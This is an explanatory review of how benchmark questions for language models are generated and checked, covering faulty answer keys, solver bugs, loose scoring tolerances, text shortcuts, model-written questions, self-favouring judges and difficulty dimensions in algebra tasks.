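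Three batches from different seeds gave identical scores at the easy sizes, but differed by at most 3 points at the middle sizes and by 12 to 16 points around the sizes where scores dropped steeply. With only 32 problems per size in each batch, chance alone would produce roughly this pattern. The agreement shows that the choice of seeds matters little, but not that the questions are sound, because a fault in the generator would affect every batch.

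### What a correct key leaves open

The bakery's best plan uses up all the oven time and all the flour. The same is true of every problem in A²utoLPBench, because the generator sets *b* = *Ax*. All eight sizes have at least as many limits as variables, and the generator checks that *A* has full column rank, which means that *Ax* = *b* has only one solution. A model can therefore read each "at most" as "exactly", solve

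*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 8 and 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 9,

and arrive at (2, 3) without optimising anything. This is a derivation from the published method, not a result that Ren and colleagues report.

The same algebra lets a model make a worse mistake and still get the correct answer. Suppose a model treats the task as finding the cheapest plan that uses at least 8 hours and at least 9 kilos, with 7 and 4 as costs. The answer is again 26, because every such plan costs at least λᵀ*b*. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model treated the numbers as limits rather than requirements. The designers could fix this by setting some of the values in λ to zero and raising the matching limits. The optimum would stay the same, but the model would have to work out which limits determine it.

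Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* that a matching answer does not prove that a model set up the right problem. In their example, the task requires 5*B* ≥ 2*A*, but the model wrote 5*B* ≤ 2*A* in both its equations and its code, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

The story around the numbers can be wrong too. Ren and colleagues check that every coefficient appears in the text, and all 256 stories passed at the first attempt. But this check would miss a story that says "at least 8 hours" instead of "at most 8 hours", or one that swaps the amounts of flour needed for bread and cakes. It can also pass a story that omits a coefficient, because the entries of *A* are all whole numbers from 1 to 5 and almost any of them will appear somewhere in a long text. They acknowledge that their proof covers the algebra but not the wording.

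Ren and colleagues' results suggest that wording matters greatly. On the original stories, written by MiMo-V2.5, MiMo-V2.5 solved 91.7% of the 40 × 40 problems, Qwen3.5 solved 87.5% and DeepSeek-V4 solved 8.3%. When DeepSeek-V4 wrote the stories instead, all four models tested scored 0% at this size, including DeepSeek-V4 itself. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the style of the text, since some layouts are harder to turn into a table. Faulty stories would produce the same result. At 30 × 30, all four models scored exactly 75% on DeepSeek-V4's stories, and if they failed on the same eight problems, those stories would be the first to check. Under either explanation, the size of the linear programs does not by itself account for DeepSeek-V4's drop at 40 × 40.

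The scoring rule adds another uncertainty. Ren and colleagues accept any answer within 1% of the key, but solvers are accurate to many digits, so an error of half a percent usually means that the model solved a different problem. In one of their examples, from the older MAMO set, a model overlooked a protein requirement, revised its program twice and reached 23.84. This counted as correct because the answer in the key is 24. The key may assume whole portions, while the model allowed fractions. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) handles such cases more carefully, accepting a solution under either assumption but only if it matches the key to within 0.000001.

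A calculation from A²utoLPBench's published number ranges shows how much a 1% tolerance can let through. Consider the rough estimate

(sum of the profits) × (sum of the limits) / (sum of all entries in *A*).

For the bakery this gives 11 × 17 / 7 = 26.7, which is 2.7% too high and would fail. In larger problems the differences average out, and at 40 × 40 the typical error is about 0.2%. The estimate would pass nearly every problem at the size where DeepSeek-V4 solved 8.3%. Under the relative tolerance of 0.01% that Wu and colleagues use, it would pass about 4% of them. Nothing suggests that any model took this shortcut, but the looser tolerance would allow it.

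Planting an answer can also fail if the generator changes the question afterwards. *Reasoning Core* reports an audit of two large collections of generators, which found serious faults in 13 of the 105 in Reasoning Gym and in nine from SynLogic, a collection of logic games. One Reasoning Gym generator sets up a capturing move in the board game Go, then adds a random stone without checking that the move still captures anything. A SynLogic generator fills a number grid correctly but then places "greater than" and "less than" signs between the cells at random. With the usual four signs, only one stored answer in 16 fits its puzzle. The auditors were comparing these collections with their own, and say the audit was neither independent nor blinded, but the code is public, so anyone can verify the faults.

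There is also a theoretical limit on generating answer keys quickly. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) considers yes-or-no versions of NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. It shows that a fast generator of such questions with correct answers can only draw on an easier class of problems, assuming that NP ≠ coNP, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. Roughly, this is because the generator's record of how it built a question is itself a short proof of the answer. Under that assumption, some "no" answers to the full problem have no short proof, so the generator can't produce those questions. The class is easier in the mathematical sense, and its questions may still be too hard for every current model. The limit doesn't apply to a generator that has time to run a slow solver.

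### Computing the answer with a solver

A solver can compute the answer after a question is generated, so the question doesn't have to be built around a known answer. Patil and colleagues, for instance, check their algebra questions with SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics. The answer key is correct if the solver works properly and receives the same problem as the model. However, computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the problem.

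A solver can also prove that an answer is the only one. Eisner does this for EnigmaForge, whose puzzles involve, for example, matching crates to people. The generator draws a solution and derives clues from it. It then gives a logic solver all the clues plus the condition that the solution is *not* the intended one. If nothing satisfies them all, the intended solution is unique. A second program checks the result by trying the possibilities one by one, and the generator discards the puzzle if the two disagree. Finally, the generator removes each clue in turn and confirms that a second solution appears, which proves that every clue is needed.

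The second program matters because solvers have bugs. Reasoning Gym's program for judging logical arguments left out one of the classical rules, so an argument like "all dogs are animals, all cats are animals, so all dogs are cats" counts as valid. In the same collection's generator of calculus problems, SymPy sometimes failed to work out an integral and returned it unsolved, as "the integral of *f*", which the generator stored as the key. The generator checked answers by differentiating them and comparing the result with *f*, a check that an unsolved integral always passes.

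Software updates can also change a solver's output, so *Reasoning Core* recommends fixing the solver version. It also advises distinguishing solver crashes from the model's wrong answers.

Timeouts cause a less visible problem. If a solver doesn't finish within the time limit, the generator usually discards the question. Suppose this happens to 20% of the questions at one level, and that a model would solve 90% of the questions the solver finishes but only 40% of the others. The model's true accuracy is 80%, but its measured accuracy is 90%. If half the questions time out at the next level, true accuracy falls to 65% while measured accuracy stays at 90%, because the generator has removed the hard questions. Questions that are slow for a solver need not be hard for a language model, however, so the bias could be smaller or even run the other way. The discards can also skew the balance of answers,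 since showing that a problem has no solution often takes longer than finding one.

Generators that discard questions for other reasons have the same problem. *Specification-Driven Benchmarking for Automated Program Repair* (Ebrahim, 2026) describes a system that produces faulty programs for models to fix. In three runs of 36 planned tasks each, it generated 33, 35 and 34 tasks and ran out of attempts on the rest. Losing six of 108 tasks is harmless if they are spread evenly across bug types, but not if they all belong to one type. Publishing the number of discarded questions for every type and level would let readers judge how evenly the losses are spread.

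Even a perfect solver can produce a wrong answer key if the question text doesn't match the program's internal data. One Reasoning Gym task asks for the number of working days between two dates. When the period runs into the next year, the question still shows the first year for both dates, so the key doesn't match the question as written. Another task writes (−2)² as −2², which by the usual convention equals −4 instead of 4. A second solver that reads the same internal data wouldn't catch either error.

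### Checking whatever the model proposes

A sudoku is quicker to check than to solve. For problems like this, a scoring program can test the model's answer against the rules. This is the fairest method when a question has several correct answers. However, some Reasoning Gym tasks store only one correct answer and mark the others wrong. One such task asks for an input that makes a program produce a given output.

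Deveci and colleagues use checking for half of ArgGYM's twelve tasks. In one, the model sees a set of premises and rules under which a claim stands, and has to add lines that overturn it. The scoring program adds these lines to the set, recomputes which claims stand, and accepts the answer if the target claim no longer stands and the result contains no contradiction. It doesn't compare the answer with a stored solution.

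The accuracy of the answer key then depends entirely on the program that works out which claims stand. Deveci and colleagues recalculated 11,400 sets of rules with a separately written program, which agreed with the original on the status of every claim. The two programs differ in how they treat two rules with identical content. This difference changed the verdicts on three of 17,640 model answers, all from wrong to right.

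The checker also needs a definition of success, and that choice can affect scores as much as the difficulty of the problem. To reward concise solutions, ArgGYM rejects any answer more than twice as long as the shortest one its generator found. In a variant of the task above, the model may also add strict rules, which have no exceptions. Every move from the first version is still legal, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate fell from 86.7% to 60.0%. Strict rules make shorter solutions possible, which lowers the length limit, so an answer that passed in the first version may be too long in the second. The extra option may also have led the model to try constructions that don't work, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

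A checker that is too lenient is worse than one that is too strict, because people rarely report points they didn't earn. One of Reasoning Gym's scoring programs gives full marks to any answer that isn't blank, because it converts both the answer and the key to true-or-false values, and any non-blank text becomes "true". Tests for computer programs have a milder form of this weakness. Ebrahim notes that a repair can pass every test and still be wrong, as happened with the weak tests in SWE-Bench Pro. He therefore plants small errors in a correct program and counts how many the tests catch. His system's tests caught 95% on average. Eisner runs two controls for the same purpose, and counts the results only if a solver given the complete puzzle scores exactly 1 and a program that copies out the story scores 0.

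### Shortcuts behind a correct key

A question can have a correct answer key and still not test what it is meant to test. CLADDER, a popular generator of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, is the clearest example. A typical question describes a causal diagram in words, gives some probabilities, and asks whether doing one thing would make another more likely. Comparing people who did it with people who didn't can be misleading, for instance if sicker patients are more likely to take a drug. The diagram is meant to show whether this is a risk.

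In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found that the diagram hardly matters for answering the questions. For many questions, comparing the first two probabilities and noting whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" almost always gives the right answer. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical model, on superficial features of the text, and it got 87% right across all question types. When they removed the diagram and the background conditions from the questions, five leading language models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

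Clarke and colleagues think the leading models most likely learned these patterns from CLADDER questions in their training data. Their best evidence comes from four open models that had probably never seen such questions. These models scored between 52% and 64% at first, and all passed 80% after training on 2,000 examples. They also improved at about the same rate despite their very different sizes, as we would expect if they were learning simple patterns. The small effect of removing the diagram is weaker evidence, because a sensible reader without a diagram would also compare the two probabilities. Either way, a high score on CLADDER doesn't show that a model can reason about causes.

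An earlier study looked for shortcuts in the language of many reasoning benchmarks and ranked CLADDER among the least affected. The result of such a test depends on which shortcuts the researchers think to check.

EnigmaForge shows that a solver can copy many individual facts directly from the documents even when every clue is proven necessary for the whole solution. A program that does only this scored 0.737 on F1, a measure of how many facts an answer gets right and how many it misses. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600 questions and scored 0.680. Eisner therefore also reports how often a model recovers every fact and takes the correct final action.

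### Auditing a generator

Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionPivot*, carried out one of the most thorough audits so far. The benchmark tests small decisions that AI systems make while they work, such as whether a booking conflicts with another. Its makers also build some of the models they rank, but the audit gives other designers a useful model to follow:

- Have someone who has not read the generator write a second solver, ideally one that starts from the question's text. Zhuang and colleagues did this for all 13 of their generated tasks, and the solvers agreed with all 600 keys in each.
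- Try to answer the questions without solving them. Koussios and colleagues did this for PetriBench with simple counts, and the makers of DecisionPivot with the words and length of each question. Partial solutions need testing as well. On DecisionPivot's task of spotting invalid tool calls, the words and length were almost useless, but checking only the format of the call gave the right answer 91.7% of the time.
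- Balance the answers at every level. ArgGYM's generator, for example, makes sure that each question about the status of claims includes all three possible statuses. Pairs of questions help too. DecisionPivot changes one detail, such as a shipping fee that moves a total from one cent below a limit to one cent above it, so that the correct answer flips. A model that ignores the detail gets one of the two right and fails the pair.
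- Have people read a sample of finished questions. At least two reviewers read each of DecisionPivot's 7,800 generated questions, and ten of the 13 tasks needed revision for ambiguous wording or shortcuts, although the intended answers were correct. If a full reading is too expensive, easy questions that a good model gets wrong are the best place to start, which is how *Reasoning Core* found many of its suspects. A random sample is also necessary to estimate how common faults are. If 5% of the questions were faulty, a sample of 60 would miss them all less than one time in 20.

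## When a language model writes the questions

The generators described so far only work for questions whose answers a program can compute. That rules out questions such as which drug suits a patient with kidney failure, or what a programmer halfway through a file wants to type next. For subjects like these, designers have a language model write the questions. Unlike in A²utoLPBench, where a model only puts a solved problem into words, the model here also decides what to ask and often supplies the answer key.

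The controls are also vaguer. A prompt line such as "write a very hard question" replaces the difficulty parameter, and the same prompt can produce different questions each time. But the method covers almost any subject and costs very little.

### From a document to a question

Most systems start from source material, have a model draft questions and answers, filter out bad ones with other models or simple programs, and then select from the rest, usually for difficulty. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) does this with a user's own documents. Its program splits the documents into passages and summarises each document. Several language models then read a passage with the summary and write questions, answers and word-for-word quotations that support the answers. Another program checks that the quotations appear in the passage, groups near-duplicate questions, and keeps one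 from each group.

The quotation check catches answers with an invented source, but a genuine quotation can still fail to support the answer. Twenty trained annotators rated 2,000 questions, with three ratings for each, and judged about 85% valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the source. The share depended on which model wrote the questions. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 96%, but its questions covered a narrow range of topics.

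To test the whole system, the team rebuilt seven MMLU subjects, such as astronomy and anatomy, from a few Wikipedia pages each, for less than $15 in total. The new questions were harder than the originals, but the paper reports that both versions ranked the models in exactly the same order. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the perfect agreement is in average scores across seven data points, which may be the seven subjects rather than the eight models tested. If so, the result shows which subjects are hard and doesn't support the claim about model order.

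Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.38. This may be partly because some subjects became harder than others. Still, a generated test for a single subject may not rank models in the same order as a human-written one.

### What a plain prompt gets wrong

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, evaluated tests that a model wrote when given only a description of the test and an instruction to write it. When GPT-4o mini was the writer, the questions were too similar to one another, many answers in the key were wrong, and the difficulty labels were only weakly related to how often models failed. Their system, BenchMaker, adds a remedy for each fault. The table shows its effect in mathematics, with the human-written MATH set for comparison.

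| Version | Score for correct keys | Correlation of stated and actual difficulty | Error rate on the hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.00 | 0.18 | 65% |
| Plain prompt | 0.69 | 0.12 | 57% |
| With more variety | 0.66 | 0.17 | 55% |
| With answer checks too | 0.99 | 0.20 | 43% |
| Finished system | 0.92 | 0.45 | 65% |

An LLM judge scored the keys on a scale where MATH gets 1, so 0.69 doesn't mean that 69% of the keys were right.

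To vary the questions, the program gives the writer random attributes for each one, such as a topic, and keeps the most distinctive of five drafts. To correct the answer keys, the writer checks each step as it goes and then answers its own finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the key, it compares the two solutions and picks one. The repeated attempts also give a better difficulty label than the writer's own rating. On language questions, that rating had a correlation of 0.09 with actual difficulty, while the share of attempts that missed the key had a correlation of 0.42.

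A question from the finished BenchMaker system costs about half a cent. Across 21 models, scores on its questions correlated at 0.93 with scores on MATH and 0.97 with scores on MMLU-Pro. As with PetriBench, high correlations are easy to get when the models range from very weak to strong, and these ranged from Vicuna-7B, an early chatbot, to DeepSeek-V3. The correlations show that BenchMaker can sort models into rough tiers, but they are weak evidence that it can rank the best ones.

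### Models as test designers

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that answer questions well also write good ones. Six models served as designers, plus two more on one subject. The subjects were computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about what other people believe. For each subject, the designers received a summary of its topics and terms, along with quotas for format and difficulty. They wrote 16,669 questions, of which 14,893 passed automatic checks, and a panel of at least ten models answered them.

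The next table shows the share of each designer's questions that failed the checks, and the average discrimination of the rest. Discrimination here means how closely success on one question goes with success on the others.

| Designer | Discarded | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
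| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of −0.62 between the two columns and conclude that many question sets look hard because they contain faulty questions. That is plausible, since a faulty question adds noise. But with six designers, a correlation this strong could easily arise by chance (*p* is about 0.19), and it drops to −0.15 without GPT-5 mini.

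The correlation between models' ability to answer questions and their ability to design them was 0.37. At most eight models did both, and with eight, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish whether good answerers make good designers. The best designer varied by subject. Qwen3-Next came last overall but had the highest discrimination of the six in Chinese-language computer science.

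Many of the surviving questions were easy. In English-language computer science, the panel of mostly small, cheap models got between 85% and 91% right, depending on the designer. A test for the strongest models needs harder questions.

### How selecting for difficulty collects mistakes

Keeping only the questions that a strong model fails makes a benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and the model gets 95% of the other 970 right, so it fails about 48.5 of them. Assume it also fails all 30 with wrong keys, because its correct answers don't match. The filtered set then has 78.5 questions, of which 30 (38%) are faulty, so a perfect model would score only 62%.

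In general, if a share *e* of the keys is wrong and the model gets a share *a* of the sound questions right, the faulty share of the hard set is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

| Wrong keys before selection | Model gets 80% of sound questions right | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 13% | 38% | 76% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |
| 7.5% | 29% | 62% | 89% |

As with the last few points on a saturated benchmark, the problem grows as models improve. Repeating the test can make the problem worse. Suppose that in the first example the model always fails 20 of the sound questions and fails each of the other 950 only 3% of the time, at random. If we keep only the questions it fails five times in a row, almost none of those 950 remain. That leaves 20 sound questions and 30 faulty ones, so 60% of the set is faulty.

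BenchMaker's results in mathematics fit this pattern. When the team added answer checks, the error rate on the hardest questions fell from 55% to 43%, and they suspect that wrong keys had made the earlier questions look harder than they were. When the system then aimed for harder questions, the error rate rose to 65% and the score for correct keys fell from 0.99 to 0.92. Selecting for difficulty can favour questions with wrong keys, because the difficulty label counts how often the writer's attempts miss the key, and a wrong key turns correct attempts into misses.

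Some systems search for failures from the start. The best-known early one is *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 proposes topics and writes questions from Wikipedia articles about them, which another model answers without the articles. GPT-4 then uses the scores to propose harder topics, much as BeTaL later proposed settings for ordinary generators. A run of eight rounds cost about $15. In history, the best model's error rate rose from 10% on the human-written questions to 44% on AutoBencher's. Gemini Pro, which ranked sixth on average on existing economics tests, came sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

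Human raters found that 5% of AutoBencher's answer keys were wrong overall, and 6.7% in history. Even if the best model on the history questions failed every one with a wrong key, those would make up only about 15% of its failures, so wrong keys don't explain most of the difficulty. It probably helps that AutoBencher selects whole topics and writes new questions about them instead of collecting individual failures. But a question with a correct key can still be off topic. Under "probability of two dependent events", one published example asks about rolling a die and tossing a coin, which are independent.

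Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026), in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, target a model's weak spots more directly. They gave Llama-3.3-70B each MATH problem five times and kept the ones it failed every time. Another model then proposed explanations for the failures, for instance that Llama often gets divisibility and remainders wrong, and Llama wrote new problems to match each explanation. It solved 45% of its own problems on divisibility and remainders, compared with 77% of MATH problems.

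That 45% is the lowest of ten results, each based on only 20 problems. The other nine ranged from 55% to 95%, and the average of all ten was 78.5%, so on the whole the new problems were no harder than MATH. The lowest result is still probably not due to chance alone, because if all ten sets were as easy as MATH, at least one result would be that low only about 2% of the time.

Faulty problems are another possible explanation. The first step keeps the problems Llama failed, which would include those with wrong answer keys. MATH has some wrong keys, such as one that misses a solution to √(3*x* + 6) = *x* + 2, so an explanation of Llama's failures could partly describe where the key is wrong. Fu and colleagues also noticed that Llama wrote more faulty problems on the topics where it was weakest. They filtered these out, took the new keys from DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-5, and checked the keys for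 agreement and by hand. The hand check makes the 45% more believable, because without it nobody could tell whether Llama had trouble solving problems on a topic or writing them.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), which tests safety, privacy and factual accuracy, reduces the risk. Answers to its factual questions must come from Wikipedia. One group of models gives feedback on difficulty while the questions are being written, a second group helps select them, and the final ranking includes only models from a third group. The selection also gives the most weight to questions on which models disagree. When every model fails a question, as often happens if the answer key is wrong, the question scores nothing for disagreement.

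### Having the model write a program

Sometimes a model can write code that computes the answer, which combines the variety of questions a language model can produce with the repeatability of an ordinary generator. Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built 202 tasks about networks this way. For each task, the model wrote a description, a program that generates random networks, and a solver that computes the answers. People then wrote test cases and found errors in about 20% of the solvers. The model revised each faulty solver until it passed the tests.

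*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human test cases with a mathematical check. Each task shows a few inputs with their outputs, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new input. The model that writes the task supplies the rule as a program, along with a second program that reverses it. The task passes if running one program after the other returns every input unchanged. Ma and colleagues prove that any task that passes has a unique solution.

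The proof shows that the rule gives one answer for each input, but more than one rule can fit the examples. Suppose the rule is to double a number, and the examples turn 0 into 0 and 2 into 4. Doubling passes the check, but squaring also fits the examples and is just as reversible for non-negative numbers. For an input of 3, the answer key gives 6, but a solver could reasonably answer 9. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and treat the simplest rule that fits as the right one. People solved 68.5% of a sample of their tasks, but it's unclear from the score alone how many of the failures came from ambiguity.

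### Do models favour their own family?

A model may do better on questions that it or a related model wrote. Much of the BenchMaker team studied this separately in *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). Seven models each wrote a benchmark and answered all seven. The team divided each model's score by the seven models' average, then compared this ratio with the same ratio on a human-written test. On models' own questions, the ratio was higher by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 10% and 6% of an average score.

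To find the cause, the team changed one part of the process at a time. In mathematics, a model gained 0.021 when it only rephrased human-written questions, and 0.025 when it chose what to ask but another model worded the questions and wrote the answer key. It gained 0.092 when it wrote only the answer key. The advantage therefore comes mostly from wrong answers in the key, because a model that makes a mistake while writing the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test.

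If so, favouritism should be small where the answer keys are reliable. For *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 write 1,800 code-completion problems, modelled on how developers use completion tools at Microsoft. Hidden tests check the answers, and two people reviewed every problem. Nine newer models took the test, and the best solved 43.5%. Models had no significant advantage on problems written by a model from their own family, and they ranked in nearly the same order on all three writers' problems, with correlations of at least 0.91. None of the nine models wrote any of the problems, so the study doesn't show whether a model has an edge on problems it wrote itself.

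Among BenchBench's English computer science questions, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on those from their own family than on others, but Claude scored 9.1 points lower on its own. Claude's questions were about three points harder for the panel as a whole, which explains only part of its gap. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) compared question sets written by different models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best even on the set GPT-4.1 wrote. GPT-4.1 therefore had no advantage large enough to put it first on its own set, but it could have had a smaller one.

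The effect seems to be strongest when a model also does the grading. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation, where a sentence can have many good translations. When models wrote the source texts and graded the translations, each one ranked itself first. These studies differ in many ways, but they suggest that designers should worry more about who supplies the answers and grades than about who writes the questions. *SOMA* (2026), a video benchmark, applies this by having Gemini 2.5 Flash fill in fixed templates and taking the answers from existing annotations.

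Favouritism also weakens the BenchMaker paper's argument that wrong keys don't affect whether the difference between two models is statistically significant. The proof assumes that both models match the wrong keys equally often. Suppose 7.5% of the keys are wrong, and one model matches 60% of those while the other matches 20%. The first then gains 0.075 × 0.4, or three percentage points, over the second without being any better.

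### Judges and shared mistakes

Designers often use an LLM judge to find faulty questions. The BenchMaker team read 80 random questions and found six faulty ones, three with wrong answer keys and three with confusing wording. Their judge caught three of the six and also flagged two questions that weren't faulty. These numbers are too small for a precise estimate, but they don't support using the judge alone.

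A judge can also remove good questions. When the team had o3-mini check the answer keys in MATH, the model gave lower marks to harder questions, apparently because they led to longer analyses with more room for error. Filtering by these marks would make a test easier. Wang and colleagues had better results with their network tasks, where the judge agreed with two experts about as well as they could hope, though the comparison covered only 20 tasks.

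Favouritism can also affect grading when models judge answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher marks than the quality justified, while Llama 3 8B marked its own too low. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern of favouritism among its three judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better, but the harmful kind of preference persists on questions the judge gets wrong, so judges are least reliable on the questions that make a test hard.

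Using several models to check an answer key helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, independently and at random. All three would pick the same wrong option with probability 0.1³ × (1/3)², or about once in 9,000 questions, so their agreement on an answer would be excellent evidence that it is correct.

But models learn from much of the same text. If doctors recently changed the recommended dose of a drug, and most of the training text is older, all three models may agree on the old dose. If 3% of the questions are like this, the check accepts them all. A fourth model trained on the same text would also give the outdated answers and score a point on each, while a better-informed model would lose those points.

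### What people still have to check

Programs can check quotations, formats and calculations. People still have to decide whether an answer key is right when no calculation can settle it, whether a careful reader could understand the question differently, and whether the question is worth asking. DevBench's reviewers most often rejected problems for faults that an answer check would not detect: the code looked like a textbook example (32% of rejections) or the task was too simple (28%).

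The more questions people read, the more precisely they can estimate the error rate. The table treats each of three published checks as a random sample.

| System | Questions read | Faulty | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker | 80 | 6 | 3% to 16% |
| BenchBench | 146 | 5 | 1% to 8% |
| YourBench | 2,000 | about 300 | 13% to 17% |

If the true rate of faulty questions is near 5%, estimating it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence requires checking about 460 questions, and to within one point about 1,800. If a sample has no faulty questions, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions checked, so showing that fewer than 1% are faulty requires a sample of about 300 with no faults.

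The readers also have to agree on what counts as a fault. Zheng and colleagues report that their two readers agreed on 97.3% of the 146 questions, but agreement was easy because most questions had no serious fault. The published figures imply that only one of the five faulty questions was flagged by both readers. In such cases, a third reader or a discussion between the first two would help more than a larger sample.

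The sample should come from the finished test, after any selection for difficulty. In the earlier example, 80 questions from the original 1,000 would contain two or three wrong keys, while the 78 or so in the hard set would contain 30. Reviewers can again start with the questions a strong model fails, but they also need a random sample of those marked correct, because the model may have matched some of the wrong keys. If they correct only the keys for questions it failed, they raise its score without removing the points it gained by matching wrong keys.

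Without a human check, no one knows the highest score a perfect model could get. If the best model scores 60% on a new hard set, it may have got 40% of the questions wrong on a sound test. Or the test may be like the one above, where 38% of the answer keys are wrong, and the model may have answered nearly all the other questions correctly.

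## What a failure on generated questions shows

A generator can produce two sets of questions that differ in only one respect, which is difficult to do with a fixed benchmark. If a model does worse on the second set, that difference must have caused the drop. An ordinary exam question may have a long text, awkward numbers and many steps, and any of these could cause a wrong answer.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) isolated a cause in this way, though with questions edited by hand. In one well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both take the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, for a reason that takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they easily can, because each purple one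 can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. The models did well on the original puzzles but often failed the trivial versions. When the team retold some of the trivial versions with new stories, such as football fans who switch teams, every model improved. The logic was the same, so the earlier failures came at least partly from memory of the original puzzle.

This kind of inference requires a setting that changes one cause of difficulty while keeping the others fixed, including text length and the size of the numbers. The model must also use the same method on easy and hard questions and have enough room to write out its answers to both. Each difficulty level needs enough questions to distinguish a sudden drop in accuracy from chance variation.

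### Nine ways to make algebra harder

Patil and colleagues, whose sums of products served as the first example of a generator, built a separate generator for each of nine sources of difficulty, which they call dimensions. Each generator is supposed to raise one dimension while keeping the other eight at their minimum.

| Dimension | Range | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Length (a sum of single digits) | 3 to 376 numbers | Most models near zero on the longest sums |
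| Tree depth (brackets within brackets) | 1 to 8 levels | All at 100% up to depth 4; only Qwen3 235B above zero at depth 8 |
| Operator | 12 kinds, from a minus sign to powers | No model below 75% |
| Parallel products | 2 to 200 products | All at 100% up to 12 and at 0% from 30 |
| Operations in each of two branches | 0 to 30 | Llama 3 8B at 17% with three operations |
| Number of solution methods | 8 problem types | No clear trend |
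| Counting (one number added repeatedly) | 5 to 300 copies | Claude 3.5 Haiku at 100% throughout |
| Dependent steps | 1 to 12 steps | GPT-4o Mini at 100% with four and 0% with five |
| Digits in a multiplication | 1 to 15 digits | All at 0% with 15 digits |

According to the paper, each level has 50 problems, all generated from seed 42. SymPy checks the answers, and the program replaces any problem that takes SymPy more than 12 seconds. The other models were DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 8B. All seven models were prompted to work step by step and put the result on a final line.

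The main finding is that all seven models collapsed between 20 and 30 parallel products, although the largest has about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest. Patil and colleagues attribute this to a limit on working memory, the ability to keep several results available at once, and call the limit "a hard architectural constraint" that larger models can't overcome.

The paper also proposes five dimensions as sufficient to profile a model: tree depth, parallel products, operations per branch, counting and dependent steps. It drops length, which it treats as a side effect of depth and dependent steps. It recommends adding harder operators, since the existing ones caused few failures. The paper doesn't test whether scores on the five predict scores on the other four or on ordinary algebra problems.

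### How many problems lie behind each score

With 50 problems per level, every score would be an even percentage, but the paper reports 17%, 25%, 67% and 75%. It also says in one place that 50 problems per *dimension* are enough, which fits these scores much better. Spread over the eight levels of tree depth, 50 problems make about six per level, and 17% and 67% are one and four out of six. Spread over the twelve levels of dependent steps, they make about four per level, which fits the scores of 25% and 50% there.

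If that is what happened, the sharp drops are less certain than they look. A model that solves 80% of four-step problems and 20% of five-step problems on average would score four out of four on the first and none out of four on the second about one time in six. GPT-4o Mini certainly got much worse, because it also scored zero at every later level, but the change may have been more gradual.

The collapse on parallel products is also clear, since every model scored zero from 30 products to 200. However, there is no level between 12 and 20 products, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain, and the models' 50% thresholds could differ by a factor of two and still look the same. The paper's main text and appendix are also inconsistent about whether Claude 3.5 Haiku or DeepSeek V3 does better on tree depth, so the results are a poor basis for ranking individual models.

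### Is it a limit of the architecture?

More products also mean more text and more arithmetic. A sum of *K* products contains 2*K* numbers and 2*K* − 1 operations, or 4*K* − 1 symbols, which is 79 symbols for 20 products and 119 for 30. In the length test, which has no products, results start to fall sharply at about 75 symbols. Length or the number of operations could therefore explain much of the collapse for most models. Qwen3 235B is an exception, because it still solved over 40% of plain sums with 201 symbols but no sums of 30 products.

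The task also requires a model to keep track of only one running total, however long the sum is, rather than 30 separate results. After working out 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 5 = 30, it can write down 36 and ignore the two products.

Tree depth has a similar problem. The paper says that a model must hold 2^*d* partial results at depth *d*, which would be 256 at depth 8. That would be true if the expression branched on both sides, but this generator nests brackets on one side only. One of its examples is

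3 + 7 × (6 + 5 × (2 + 5 × (3 + 3 × 4))).

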